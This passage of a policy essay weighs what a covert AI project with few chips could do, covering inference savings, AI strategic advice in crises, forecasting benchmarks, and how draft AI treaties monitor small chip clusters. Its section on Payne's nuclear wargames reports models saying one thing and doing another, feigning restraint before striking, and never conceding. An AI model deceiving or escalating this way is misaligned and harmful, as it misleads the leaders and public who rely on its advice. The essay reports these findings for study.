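A small project would do better to look for savings in inference, which take less computing power to test. A quarter of the innovations on Barnett's list took almost no computation to develop, mostly because they produce the same mathematical result more efficiently. The project can check such a change without training a model, by running the old and new programs on the same input, comparing their answers and timing both. Some of these innovations only help large groups of chips work together, but others would be useful on a single server. These savings let the project run more copies immediately.

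They also have limits. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, improving it can at most double its speed. The slowest remaining step also soon accounts for most of the time. If producing a token involves two steps of equal length, making one of them a hundred times faster makes the whole process only 1.98 times as fast.

More copies could search for further savings, which would make room for still more copies. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their model but think it is weak at present, because agents run out of good ideas quickly. From tests on NanoGPT, METR estimated that an agent gets better results than human researchers for the same money only up to a budget of at most about $3,000. Human researchers need roughly $2,500 for each 1% of improvement. If 80% of the $3,000 goes to experiments and a chip costs $2.50 an hour, the agent reaches that limit after about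 five days on one server. A hidden project might find the easy savings in its first week and very few after that.

A better model might not get stuck so soon. For AI progress to keep accelerating without more chips or people, each one-point rise in a common index of model ability would have to make AI research 15% more productive, according to a rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues. They estimate that the recent figure is at most 9%, though rising. Jaffe and Sherburn also count the effect of better-chosen experiments, and find that the acceleration could sustain itself in a fully automated company if recent trends continue and their small tasks are a good guide to research on the largest models.

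A hidden project's research would start out slow because it would have few chips. In *AI 2040*, a project with 62,500 times as many chips as one server still needs more than ten years to reach superintelligence. A very small project would probably gain more from other people's ideas than from its own. Improvements to public software made DeepSeek V4 Pro run about 1.7 times as fast over six weeks. A few copies could adapt improvements like these to the project's own chips and check that they work.

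## Strategic advice to a leader in a crisis

AI research needs chips for experiments, but advising a leader needs only a model and somebody to read what it writes. One running copy writes 2.6 million words a day, or 1,800 a minute, while most people read about 240 a minute. A leader who spends an hour a day on the model's reports can read 14,400 words, which one copy can write in eight minutes. Even if the copy writes a hundred words of working for every word the leader sees, it can finish a day's reports in about 13 hours.

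During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, a group of advisers known as the Executive Committee argued for days about how President Kennedy should respond to Soviet missiles in Cuba. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, puts their recorded discussions at 260,000 words over 43 hours of meetings. One copy of the model could write that much in under two and a half hours.

A leader in a crisis reads only a few pages of advice, so more would not help. Extra copies of the model are useful only if they improve those pages, which they might do by comparing more options, criticising one another's work or sifting intelligence.

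### What extra copies can add

In a crisis that lasts only days, a whole server would be much more useful than a single copy, because the number of paths to analyze grows quickly with each move. Suppose a leader has eight options, the rival has eight possible replies to each, and the leader has eight responses to each reply. If analyzing each of the 512 resulting paths takes 50,000 tokens, one copy would need a week to analyze them all, and twenty copies would need nine hours.

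Looking one move further ahead would multiply the work by eight, so twenty copies would need three days, while a large fleet would still finish in minutes. But distant moves are hard to predict. If each prediction of the rival's reply is right 70% of the time, a plan that depends on three of them has a 34% chance of going as expected.

Copies can also check each other. One can draft a plan, another can play the rival and a third can look for errors. Something like this happened in Anthropic's work on HAWK, where one agent rescued an idea that another had rejected. However, copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of ρ, then averaging the estimates of *n* copies gives

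typical error = error of one copy × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ *n*)

If ρ is 0.8, which is a guess, twenty copies reduce the error by 10% and a million copies by just under 11%.

Forecasting contests also suggest that adding more forecasters to a team soon stops improving its results. The platform Metaculus regularly compares AI forecasting bots with ten of its best human forecasters. In the spring 2026 contest, the best bot scored 4.5 points per question below the humans, and teams of the best two to ten bots scored about 2 below, regardless of size. Larger teams did worse because they included weaker bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in the summer contest, the ten best bots together were 0.26 points behind the humans, while all 274 together were 12.08 behind.

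Sifting intelligence may need many servers, because the amount of reading depends on how much the rival writes. In the cautious test used earlier, a server reads about 7,000 tokens a second. That is 600 million tokens a day, or 1.2 million intercepted messages if they average 500 tokens each. A state that records 100 million messages a day would need more than 80 servers to read them all. A smaller project would have to use ordinary software to choose what the model reads, for instance by sender or keyword, and the software might discard an important message.

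Reading everything also produces false alarms. Suppose that ten of a million messages are important, and that the model flags all ten along with 1% of the rest. That leaves about 10,000 messages to check, of which one in a thousand is important. If each check takes 2,000 tokens, twenty copies could check them all in seven hours. A small project can therefore read a shortlist closely, but it may not be able to read all the messages needed to produce one.

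### Three models in a simulated nuclear crisis

In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that several language models tended to escalate in wargames, and Lamparth and colleagues found that models were more aggressive than human experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Those studies mostly used single decisions or simple rules. Kenneth Payne of King's College London wanted to see what happens over many turns, when each side can build a reputation and exploit it.

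In Payne's study, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. They played 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played once against itself. The scenarios included a contest over resources, a test of an alliance and a crisis in which each side feared a first strike. Twelve games had a deadline.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public statement of its intentions and a private action, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time, and their 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced an action with a more aggressive one, and only the player whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

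| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Actions that matched its stated intention | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 72–75% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 50% | 25% | 38% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 72–75% | 0% | 75% |

In 95% of the games, both sides at least made nuclear threats or put their forces on alert. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when simulated accidents pushed its already extreme choices further. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, and no model ever chose one, even when losing badly. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

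The models also used deception, in different ways. When the stakes were low, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time, which built trust. When the stakes were higher, most of its actions were more aggressive than its announcements. Gemini was unpredictable throughout. In one game with a deadline, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns, then launched a large nuclear attack on turn 19. An accident turned that attack into all-out war.

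Gemini, its opponent in that game, had predicted the use of only conventional forces. In another game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's empty threats "may mask the actual transition to a strategic strike", but still predicted another threat, and GPT-5.2 struck instead. This is worrying for anyone who wants an AI adviser, because Gemini identified the danger but left it out of its forecast.

The effect of deadlines is also worrying because most real crises have one. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. A leader might therefore get opposite advice depending on how an aide describes the time available. Payne points out that only certain scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios could partly explain the difference.

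The study is weaker evidence about how models advise leaders than about how they play them. The models acted as leaders, and a model that has to list a plan's risks for somebody else may behave differently. The instructions also encouraged boldness, for example by telling a rising power that its opportunity might not come again. No humans played the same games, so nobody knows whether humans would have been more careful. All three models are also much less capable than the best models of December 2026.

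A small project could at least test how stable its model's advice is. *The Prompt War* (2025), an experiment on military intervention, shows a simple way to do this. It varied seven facts about a conflict, such as the probability of victory and the expected casualties, and gave each version to a model 100 times because the model's choice could change from one run to the next. If an answer takes 5,000 tokens, twenty copies can produce 100 answers in about ten minutes. If the recommendation flips when the deadline is removed from the prompt, knowing that could be more useful to a leader than the recommendation itself.

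### AI against expert forecasters

Advice is hard to grade, but much of it depends on predictions, which are easier to grade. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recalls that in the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts often disagreed about the course of the Cold War. Tetlock later compared forecasters' predictions with what happened. The people with the best records became known as superforecasters.

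AI has nearly caught up with them on ordinary questions, which cover geopolitics along with economics, science, sport and other subjects. For a yes-or-no question, Metaculus compares bots and humans with

score = 100 × ln(probability the bots gave to the actual outcome ÷ probability the humans gave to it)

In the second quarter of 2025, the bots' average score was −20, meaning they typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the humans did. By the summer of 2026, the average was −0.26, a difference of 0.3%, which could easily be due to chance. Four of the ten humans still beat every individual bot.

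Results are similar on ForecastBench, a separate test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters. One system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets, where people bet on future events.

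Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes this. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has a stake in the result, but some of its objections are good. The human forecasts date from 2024, and the forecasters worked mostly alone, although superforecasters do better in teams. The AI systems may also be copying market prices, since an earlier analysis found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen. Dominus (2026), writing on a forecasting forum, calculated that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, human or AI, had reliably beaten the market price they were given.

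Any reliance on copying public forecasts would matter a great deal in a covert adviser, because nobody runs a public market on whether a rival would back down if a state secretly moved its submarines. The model would have to make its own estimate. The Metaculus results suggest that good bots can reason well, but they don't show how much accuracy the bots would lose without public forecasts to read.

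Speed is a clearer advantage. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, says a model can do research in half an hour that would take a person a week. For one question, the company's system read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board. A leader facing a sudden crisis in an unfamiliar country might value fast research like this more than a small gain in accuracy.

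### Predicting the effect of a choice

A leader mostly wants to know what will happen if the state takes a particular action. The Forecasting Research Institute tested such conditional questions in about 2025 and found that AI did significantly worse on them than on ordinary forecasting questions. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that experts think the best AI systems have improved but are still worse at this than top superforecasters.

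Even a correct answer to a conditional question can mislead. Suppose a model finds that war follows 40% of the time when states mobilise their armies and 5% of the time when they don't. Mobilising may provoke wars, but states also mobilise when they already expect one. To judge whether mobilising is safe, a leader needs to know how much of that difference it causes.

One approach is to list other facts that affect the outcome and ask the model about every combination. Ten yes-or-no facts make 2^10, or 1,024, combinations. That is too many for a team of people to work through, but twenty copies could finish in 18 hours at 50,000 tokens per combination. Alexander reports that at least one company does something similar, though nobody has studied how well it works.

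The institute is testing causal forecasts on *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which players build rival civilisations. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to learn what that decision caused. A hidden project could test its own adviser in the same way. But human rivals don't follow a game's rules, so a model that forecasts *Freeciv* well may still wrongly predict what a frightened general will do.

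Unprecedented events are hard for everyone to forecast. In the summer of 2026, forecasters put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year at only 5%, and OpenAI solved one in September. One miss proves little, but Alexander describes a pattern of underestimating AI progress every year. A crisis involving new weapons or new AI might be just as hard to forecast.

### Officers and governments with AI advisers

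People can misuse a machine's good advice by trusting the machine too much (automation bias) or too little (algorithm aversion). *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy, which trains army officers, with the general public in an experiment on national security decisions. The military group had a more accurate view of AI and was less prone to automation bias, perhaps because of its training. More senior officers may behave differently, so the study recommends similar experiments with them. It also warns that procedures can undo the benefit of training, for example if they require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies.

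Several governments have given AI some kind of advisory role. In 2023 Romania's prime minister introduced an AI "honorary adviser" called Ion, meant to collect citizens' opinions from social media. The United Arab Emirates announced in 2025 that an AI system would be an advisory member of its cabinet from January 2026. The Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in 2025 that he often asked ChatGPT and a French chatbot for a second opinion, and critics complained that he trusted them too much.

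None of these governments appears to have published evidence that the advice improved a decision. Other announcements are about AI in government more generally. In *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026), the British Cabinet Office promises to put AI at the centre of government, but through a taskforce of people under Lord Vallance. Armed forces are also interested in software that proposes plans, and *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026), co-written by a South Korean lieutenant colonel, sets out a design for such software.

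The most important uses may be secret, and a government would have good reason to keep quiet about an AI model that had helped in a crisis. Even the government might struggle to judge how much the model had helped.

### Why good advice is hard to recognise

Strategic advice is harder to check than a mathematical proof or a codebreaker's key. A leader who follows it never sees what would have happened otherwise, and the outcome also depends on luck and on what the rival does.

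Suppose one adviser's recommendations turn out well 70% of the time and another's 60%, which is a large difference in skill. If each advises on ten crises, the better adviser will have the better record only about 60% of the time. They will tie 17% of the time, and the worse adviser will come out ahead 24% of the time. Few leaders face ten serious crises, and they face them with one set of advisers.

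Past crises are a poor test of the model's advice, because its training data includes how they ended. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) cites research showing that telling a model to ignore a known outcome does not reliably work. A hidden project could instead have its model forecast hundreds of ordinary events over a few months and score the results. That would reveal a bad forecaster, but not whether the model chooses well between a blockade and an air strike, since the state can try only one of them.

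A leader may also ignore good advice. In the spring of 1941, Soviet intelligence repeatedly warned Stalin that Germany was about to invade, and he dismissed the warnings as disinformation. A better analyst would probably have met the same disbelief. A leader who has worked with a minister for years knows when the minister tends to exaggerate, but may not know this about an AI adviser. De Neufville argues that decision-makers need to know why something is likely and what would change it, because a bare probability gives them little to act on. A model can supply those reasons at length, but it can also write persuasive reasons for bad advice.

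Rivals may have equally good advisers, which would make a hidden model less valuable. Advice takes so little computing that a state could get it from the models an agreement lets it run openly. Alexander estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialised forecasting systems, so a rival may not need one. A hidden model much more capable than the permitted ones could still give an advantage, but nobody knows how much more of a rival's behaviour is predictable.

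A state that followed its AI adviser too closely could become easier to predict. A rival with the same model could ask it what it would recommend to the other side. In Payne's games, opponents learned GPT-5.2's habits and exploited its restraint, until a deadline changed its behaviour.

### One avoided blunder

The best argument for a covert adviser is that a single bad decision can lose a state more than years of ordinary work could gain. In 1982 Argentina's military government seized the Falkland Islands, expecting Britain not to fight for them. Britain did, Argentina lost within eleven weeks, and the general who had ordered the invasion fell from power. The plan depended on its forecast of Britain's response, and a few copies of a good model could have spent days looking for errors in that forecast.

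A rough calculation shows how large the gain could be. In a given crisis,

expected gain = fall in the chance of a blunder × chance that the leader listens × cost of the blunder

Suppose the blunder is a war that would cost the country three years of output. If the model's advice would lower the chance of war from 20% to 15%, and the leader follows it half the time, the expected gain is 0.05 × 0.5 × 3, or 7.5% of a year's output. For a $2 trillion economy, that is $150 billion from perhaps one server, far more than twenty copies could produce doing ordinary work.

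If the model instead raises the chance of war by five percentage points, the expected loss is also $150 billion, and the leader would have trouble telling a model that raises the chance from one that lowers it. Payne's models never made a concession, which is a reason to take the possibility of harmful advice seriously. Avoiding a war also usually benefits the rival, so it may leave a state much better off without giving it any advantage over the rival.

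A leader can reduce the risk by using the model to find weaknesses in plans, and leaving the choice of plan to people. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, Kennedy's military chiefs pressed for air strikes and an invasion. They did not know that Soviet forces on the island already had tactical nuclear weapons, which they might have used against the invaders. A model could not have worked out by reasoning alone that the weapons were there, but it could have pointed out that the plan assumed they were not. Kennedy's staff could have judged that objection without having to trust the model.

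## How draft treaties treat small clusters of chips

An AI model that advises a leader may need only one server, and most proposals for AI agreements would not restrict a single server. These proposals are mainly meant to stop states from training more powerful models, which takes far more chips than running an existing one.

### A threshold of sixteen chips

One of the strictest proposals is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit. It contains a full draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues think superintelligence built too early could kill everyone.

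Under the draft, states must keep every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor. A cluster of exactly 16 is still allowed elsewhere. The same rule covers any cluster whose chips have more than 1,280 GB of memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s.

The memory limit makes a large difference for chips like Nvidia's H20, which has 96 GB of memory but little computing power. A state could keep more than a hundred H20s undeclared under a limit on computing power alone, but the memory limit reduces that to 13. This corrects much of the error of measuring inference capacity in H100-equivalents, although the limit was added to prevent illegal training spread over several sites.

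The draft also bans training runs above 10^24 calculations, about a third of what DeepSeek-V3 took, and requires inspectors to approve any run above 10^22. It sets the chip threshold at 16 partly because 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 and two years to reach 10^24. MIRI's *Summary* describes the thresholds as a way to prevent the training of superintelligence while sparing most household and personal use. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many.

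Smaller clusters would also be difficult to find. The authors expect 10,000 chips in one place to be fairly easy to find, are unsure about 1,000, and think fewer than 100 may be quite hard to find. The table combines their figures with the cautious rate of 20 copies per eight chips.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^22 calculations | Time to 10^24 calculations | Target for finding all clusters above this size | Running copies |
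|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | day 1 | 25,000 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | day 10 | 2,500 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 4 months | day 100 | 250 |
| 16 | 1 week | 2 years | year 2 | 40 |

The treaty text gives states only 120 days to declare everything above the limit, so the two-year target in its appendix is probably more realistic for the smallest clusters.

A chip limit restricts training much more than inference. With a hundredth of the chips, a training run takes a hundred times as long, and stopping it early leaves a weaker model. But a small cluster running a finished model produces useful answers on the first day.

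### What sixteen H100s can run

A model of one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 of the 1,280 GB. The other 280 GB would hold about 31 contexts of 128,000 tokens if each token takes 70 KB, as in a DeepSeek-style model. The table's figure of 40 copies comes from tests on H200s, whose memory is faster, so 30 is a safer guess for H100s.

Thirty copies write about 104 million tokens a day. In seven hours they could write as much as Claude did for its result on the zeta function, and in ten days as much as it did for the AES attack. The 130 billion tokens of the Navier–Stokes run would take them nearly three and a half years. An ordinary server with eight H200s also falls below the memory limit.

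The draft treaty would allow a state to own such a cluster and use it to run a model trained before the agreement. The state could also have the model look for flaws in a rival's cipher, because the draft restricts only AI research.

The threshold can still make sense, because the draft is meant to let people keep using existing models, and it allows this at large declared sites too. So a state with an ordinary model would gain little from a small undeclared cluster except privacy, but the cluster matters much more if the state has a model that its rivals lack.

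The paper also says that, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem capable enough for their inference to do much to advance superintelligence. It warns that if a model could cause catastrophic harm through inference, an agreement would also have to control inference, using more invasive measures. The assessment of existing models soon became outdated. By October 2026, a model had chosen AI experiments more efficiently than the best human experts on the TasteVal test.

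The draft lets its technical body change the cluster limit, and 8 H100-equivalents is mentioned as a possibility. That would cut the memory limit to 640 GB, slightly too little for DeepSeek-V3 at one byte per parameter. A lower limit could therefore reduce the number of copies an undeclared cluster can run and keep it from running the largest models at full speed. But smaller models would still fit, and inspectors would have to find even smaller clusters.

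### Schemes that start at thousands of chips

Baker and colleagues propose six ways to check compliance, which they call layers. Three are technical: security features inside chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are national intelligence, whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff. Each layer is meant to provide separate evidence, so one can fail without the others failing.

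The scheme covers any use of computing equal to the output of thousands of chips over several months. If that means at least 2,000 chips for two months, the threshold is about 2.9 million chip-hours. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run probably used around a million, so even a run with ten thousand agents would fall below the threshold. The state would still have to declare a data centre with thousands of chips, but it would not have to account for a single run of that size.

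Baker and colleagues chose this scope partly to limit intrusion and partly because verification often relies on samples and approximations, which may not distinguish a small violation from an ordinary measurement error. They acknowledge that an advanced model may be dangerous even without large-scale deployment. They think two of the layers, the security features and the devices that read data between chips, might also work for small deployments. But both would need to be in place on the chips concerned, so these layers offer little help with a cluster nobody knows about.

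Koopmanschap and Barten found that the eight proposals they compared focus more on controlling monitored chips than on finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of an agreement to fail as the chip threshold falls. Lowering the threshold achieves little if nobody can enforce it. The 1.5 million hidden chips in *AI 2040*'s median estimate would be an enormous violation under both the MIRI draft and Baker and colleagues' scheme. To cover a single server, an agreement needs measures that don't depend on finding the chips.

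### Securing the model

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests keeping a model's weights in one or a few heavily protected data centres from training onward, and watching those sites closely. Because a state cannot run a model without its weights, this would stop a thief with eight chips as effectively as one with a million. It may also be the only way to monitor all inference on a model.

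The main drawback is that protection against the most capable states could take many years to develop. Developers would also have to give up publishing such models and running them wherever chips are cheapest.

Security against theft comes too late for many models. By the MIRI authors' count, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 calculations by mid-2025. Many of these are public, and the authors think stopping people from using them is infeasible. Security against theft also doesn't restrain a state that trained the model itself. Other countries would need a way to confirm that the state was not secretly copying its own model.

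Security could still prevent a covert project from getting newer models. Judging by the FrontierMath Erdős results, restricting a project to an old model might limit it more than taking away half its chips.

### Limits on research

The MIRI draft would ban or monitor research that makes general AI models much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also cover research on better AI chips and on methods for training outside monitored facilities. Work on particular applications, such as medicine or materials, would remain unrestricted.

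The limits on research are meant to keep better algorithms from undermining the limit on chips. If training needs a third as much computation each year, the rate given earlier, then four years from now 16 chips could do what takes about 1,300 today. The research limits would also slow the flow of public ideas and software to a covert project.

Restricting AI research would mean losing the benefits it would have brought, and perhaps imprisoning people who continue it. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) guesses that making the research illegal would reduce the total effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. The MIRI authors call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but consider it necessary here.

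An agreement would also be hard to enforce because, as Scher points out, no known method can reliably detect a cluster of eight H100s, which would have been enough for about half of the innovations on Barnett's list. Enforcing it would therefore require monitoring researchers as well as chips. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people are able to advance the leading models, a manageable number to monitor. But if AI models take over most of the research, interviews with human researchers will reveal less.

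Even perfect limits on AI research would not cover the other uses of a few copies, because a model that can already find flaws in ciphers or advise a leader is useful without further improvement.

### Protecting whistleblowers

People who know about a secret project can report it even if satellites can't detect it. The MIRI draft would forbid retaliation against them, cancel any contract that required their silence, and offer asylum to them and their families. Scher adds that they could also be rewarded, as informants are by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which three people shared $83 million after reporting that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused its customers' money.

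A large state could easily afford this, and governments could set up such a programme without inventing anything. The larger problem is political. The MIRI researchers warn that people may see rewards as paying citizens to betray their own countries, and their draft does not require them. Wasil and colleagues doubt that incentives alone would work against a determined government, and also suggest regular in-person interviews.

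The number of people involved matters a great deal. If each of *n* people has an independent chance *p* of reporting the project in a given year, then

chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4. If each person on a secret project of that size had a 1% chance per year of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 94% a year. For a team of ten, it would be 10% a year, or about 40% over five years. These numbers are only illustrative, because they assume that people act independently, and real people influence one another.

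The MIRI draft's appendix rates whistleblower programmes as very useful to foreign inspectors for clusters as small as 16 chips. Baker and colleagues think such programmes are unlikely to be reliable for small deployments, because so few people are involved. That is probably right for a project that only runs a finished model. But using a weapons design or a broken cipher often takes many more people, so someone well outside the AI team may report the project.

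### Intelligence and inspections

States already spy on each other's weapons programmes, and the MIRI draft relies heavily on this. The United States and China would each look for cheating themselves, and neither would be allowed to interfere with the other's satellites or other remote monitoring. There is some precedent for sharing the results, since states have given the International Atomic Energy Agency satellite images and documents that helped it investigate undeclared nuclear work in Iran.

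Scher expects secret AI research to be harder to find than past weapons programmes, because its only conspicuous parts are chips and data centres, and it may need few of them. Intelligence agencies would have to rely more on intercepted communications, financial records and human sources. If only a few copies of a model are running, agencies may be more likely to notice the results than the copies themselves, for instance if a rival acts as though it had read their messages.

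The agencies already exist, so the additional drawbacks are mostly political. Wasil and colleagues note that inspections in particular can raise concerns about privacy and national sovereignty, and the number of ordinary buildings under suspicion grows as the sites get smaller. Baker and colleagues add that third parties have trouble checking intelligence. A state may be sure that its rival is cheating but unable to convince anyone else without revealing its sources.

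An inspection could confirm or dispel a suspicion, but under the MIRI draft the agreement's Executive Council must first approve it unanimously. The state must then admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. The council's first members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives a suspected state no right to refuse such an inspection, though according to Scher no member has ever requested one.

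### Making the gains smaller

Governments can also prepare for a covert project that nobody finds. Baker and colleagues think no agreement can block a given AI ability forever, because chips and algorithms keep improving, so defences will eventually be needed. They suggest using verification to help defenders understand and use each new ability before it spreads.

Ciphers are the clearest case. If a rival replaces a weak cipher before a hidden project finds the flaw, the discovery is worth much less. In 2024 the White House estimated that moving the American government's priority systems to post-quantum cryptography would cost about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035, excluding national security systems. The threat from quantum computers justifies most of that spending, even without the risk from a hidden project.

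Finding the flaws first takes far fewer resources. The 500 copies that could match the AES attack in about 14 hours would fit on 25 servers. This is one of the few cases where a large permitted fleet directly reduces the value of a small hidden one. This defense works only if defenders are free to search for flaws, so pauses in cryptographic research like the one in 2026 would weaken it.

New ciphers leave already recorded messages exposed and may have flaws of their own, as HAWK did. The MIRI authors object more broadly to relying on defence, because some attacks, possibly including biological weapons, may always be cheaper than protection against them. Even where defenders can eventually win, attackers may be able to act after the new models become available and before the repairs are finished.

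The main safeguard against nuclear weapons is that states already guard and track the fissile material needed to build them. Strategic advice requires no comparable material that states could control. The best protection against a well-advised rival may be to have equally good advice and avoid mistakes the rival could exploit.
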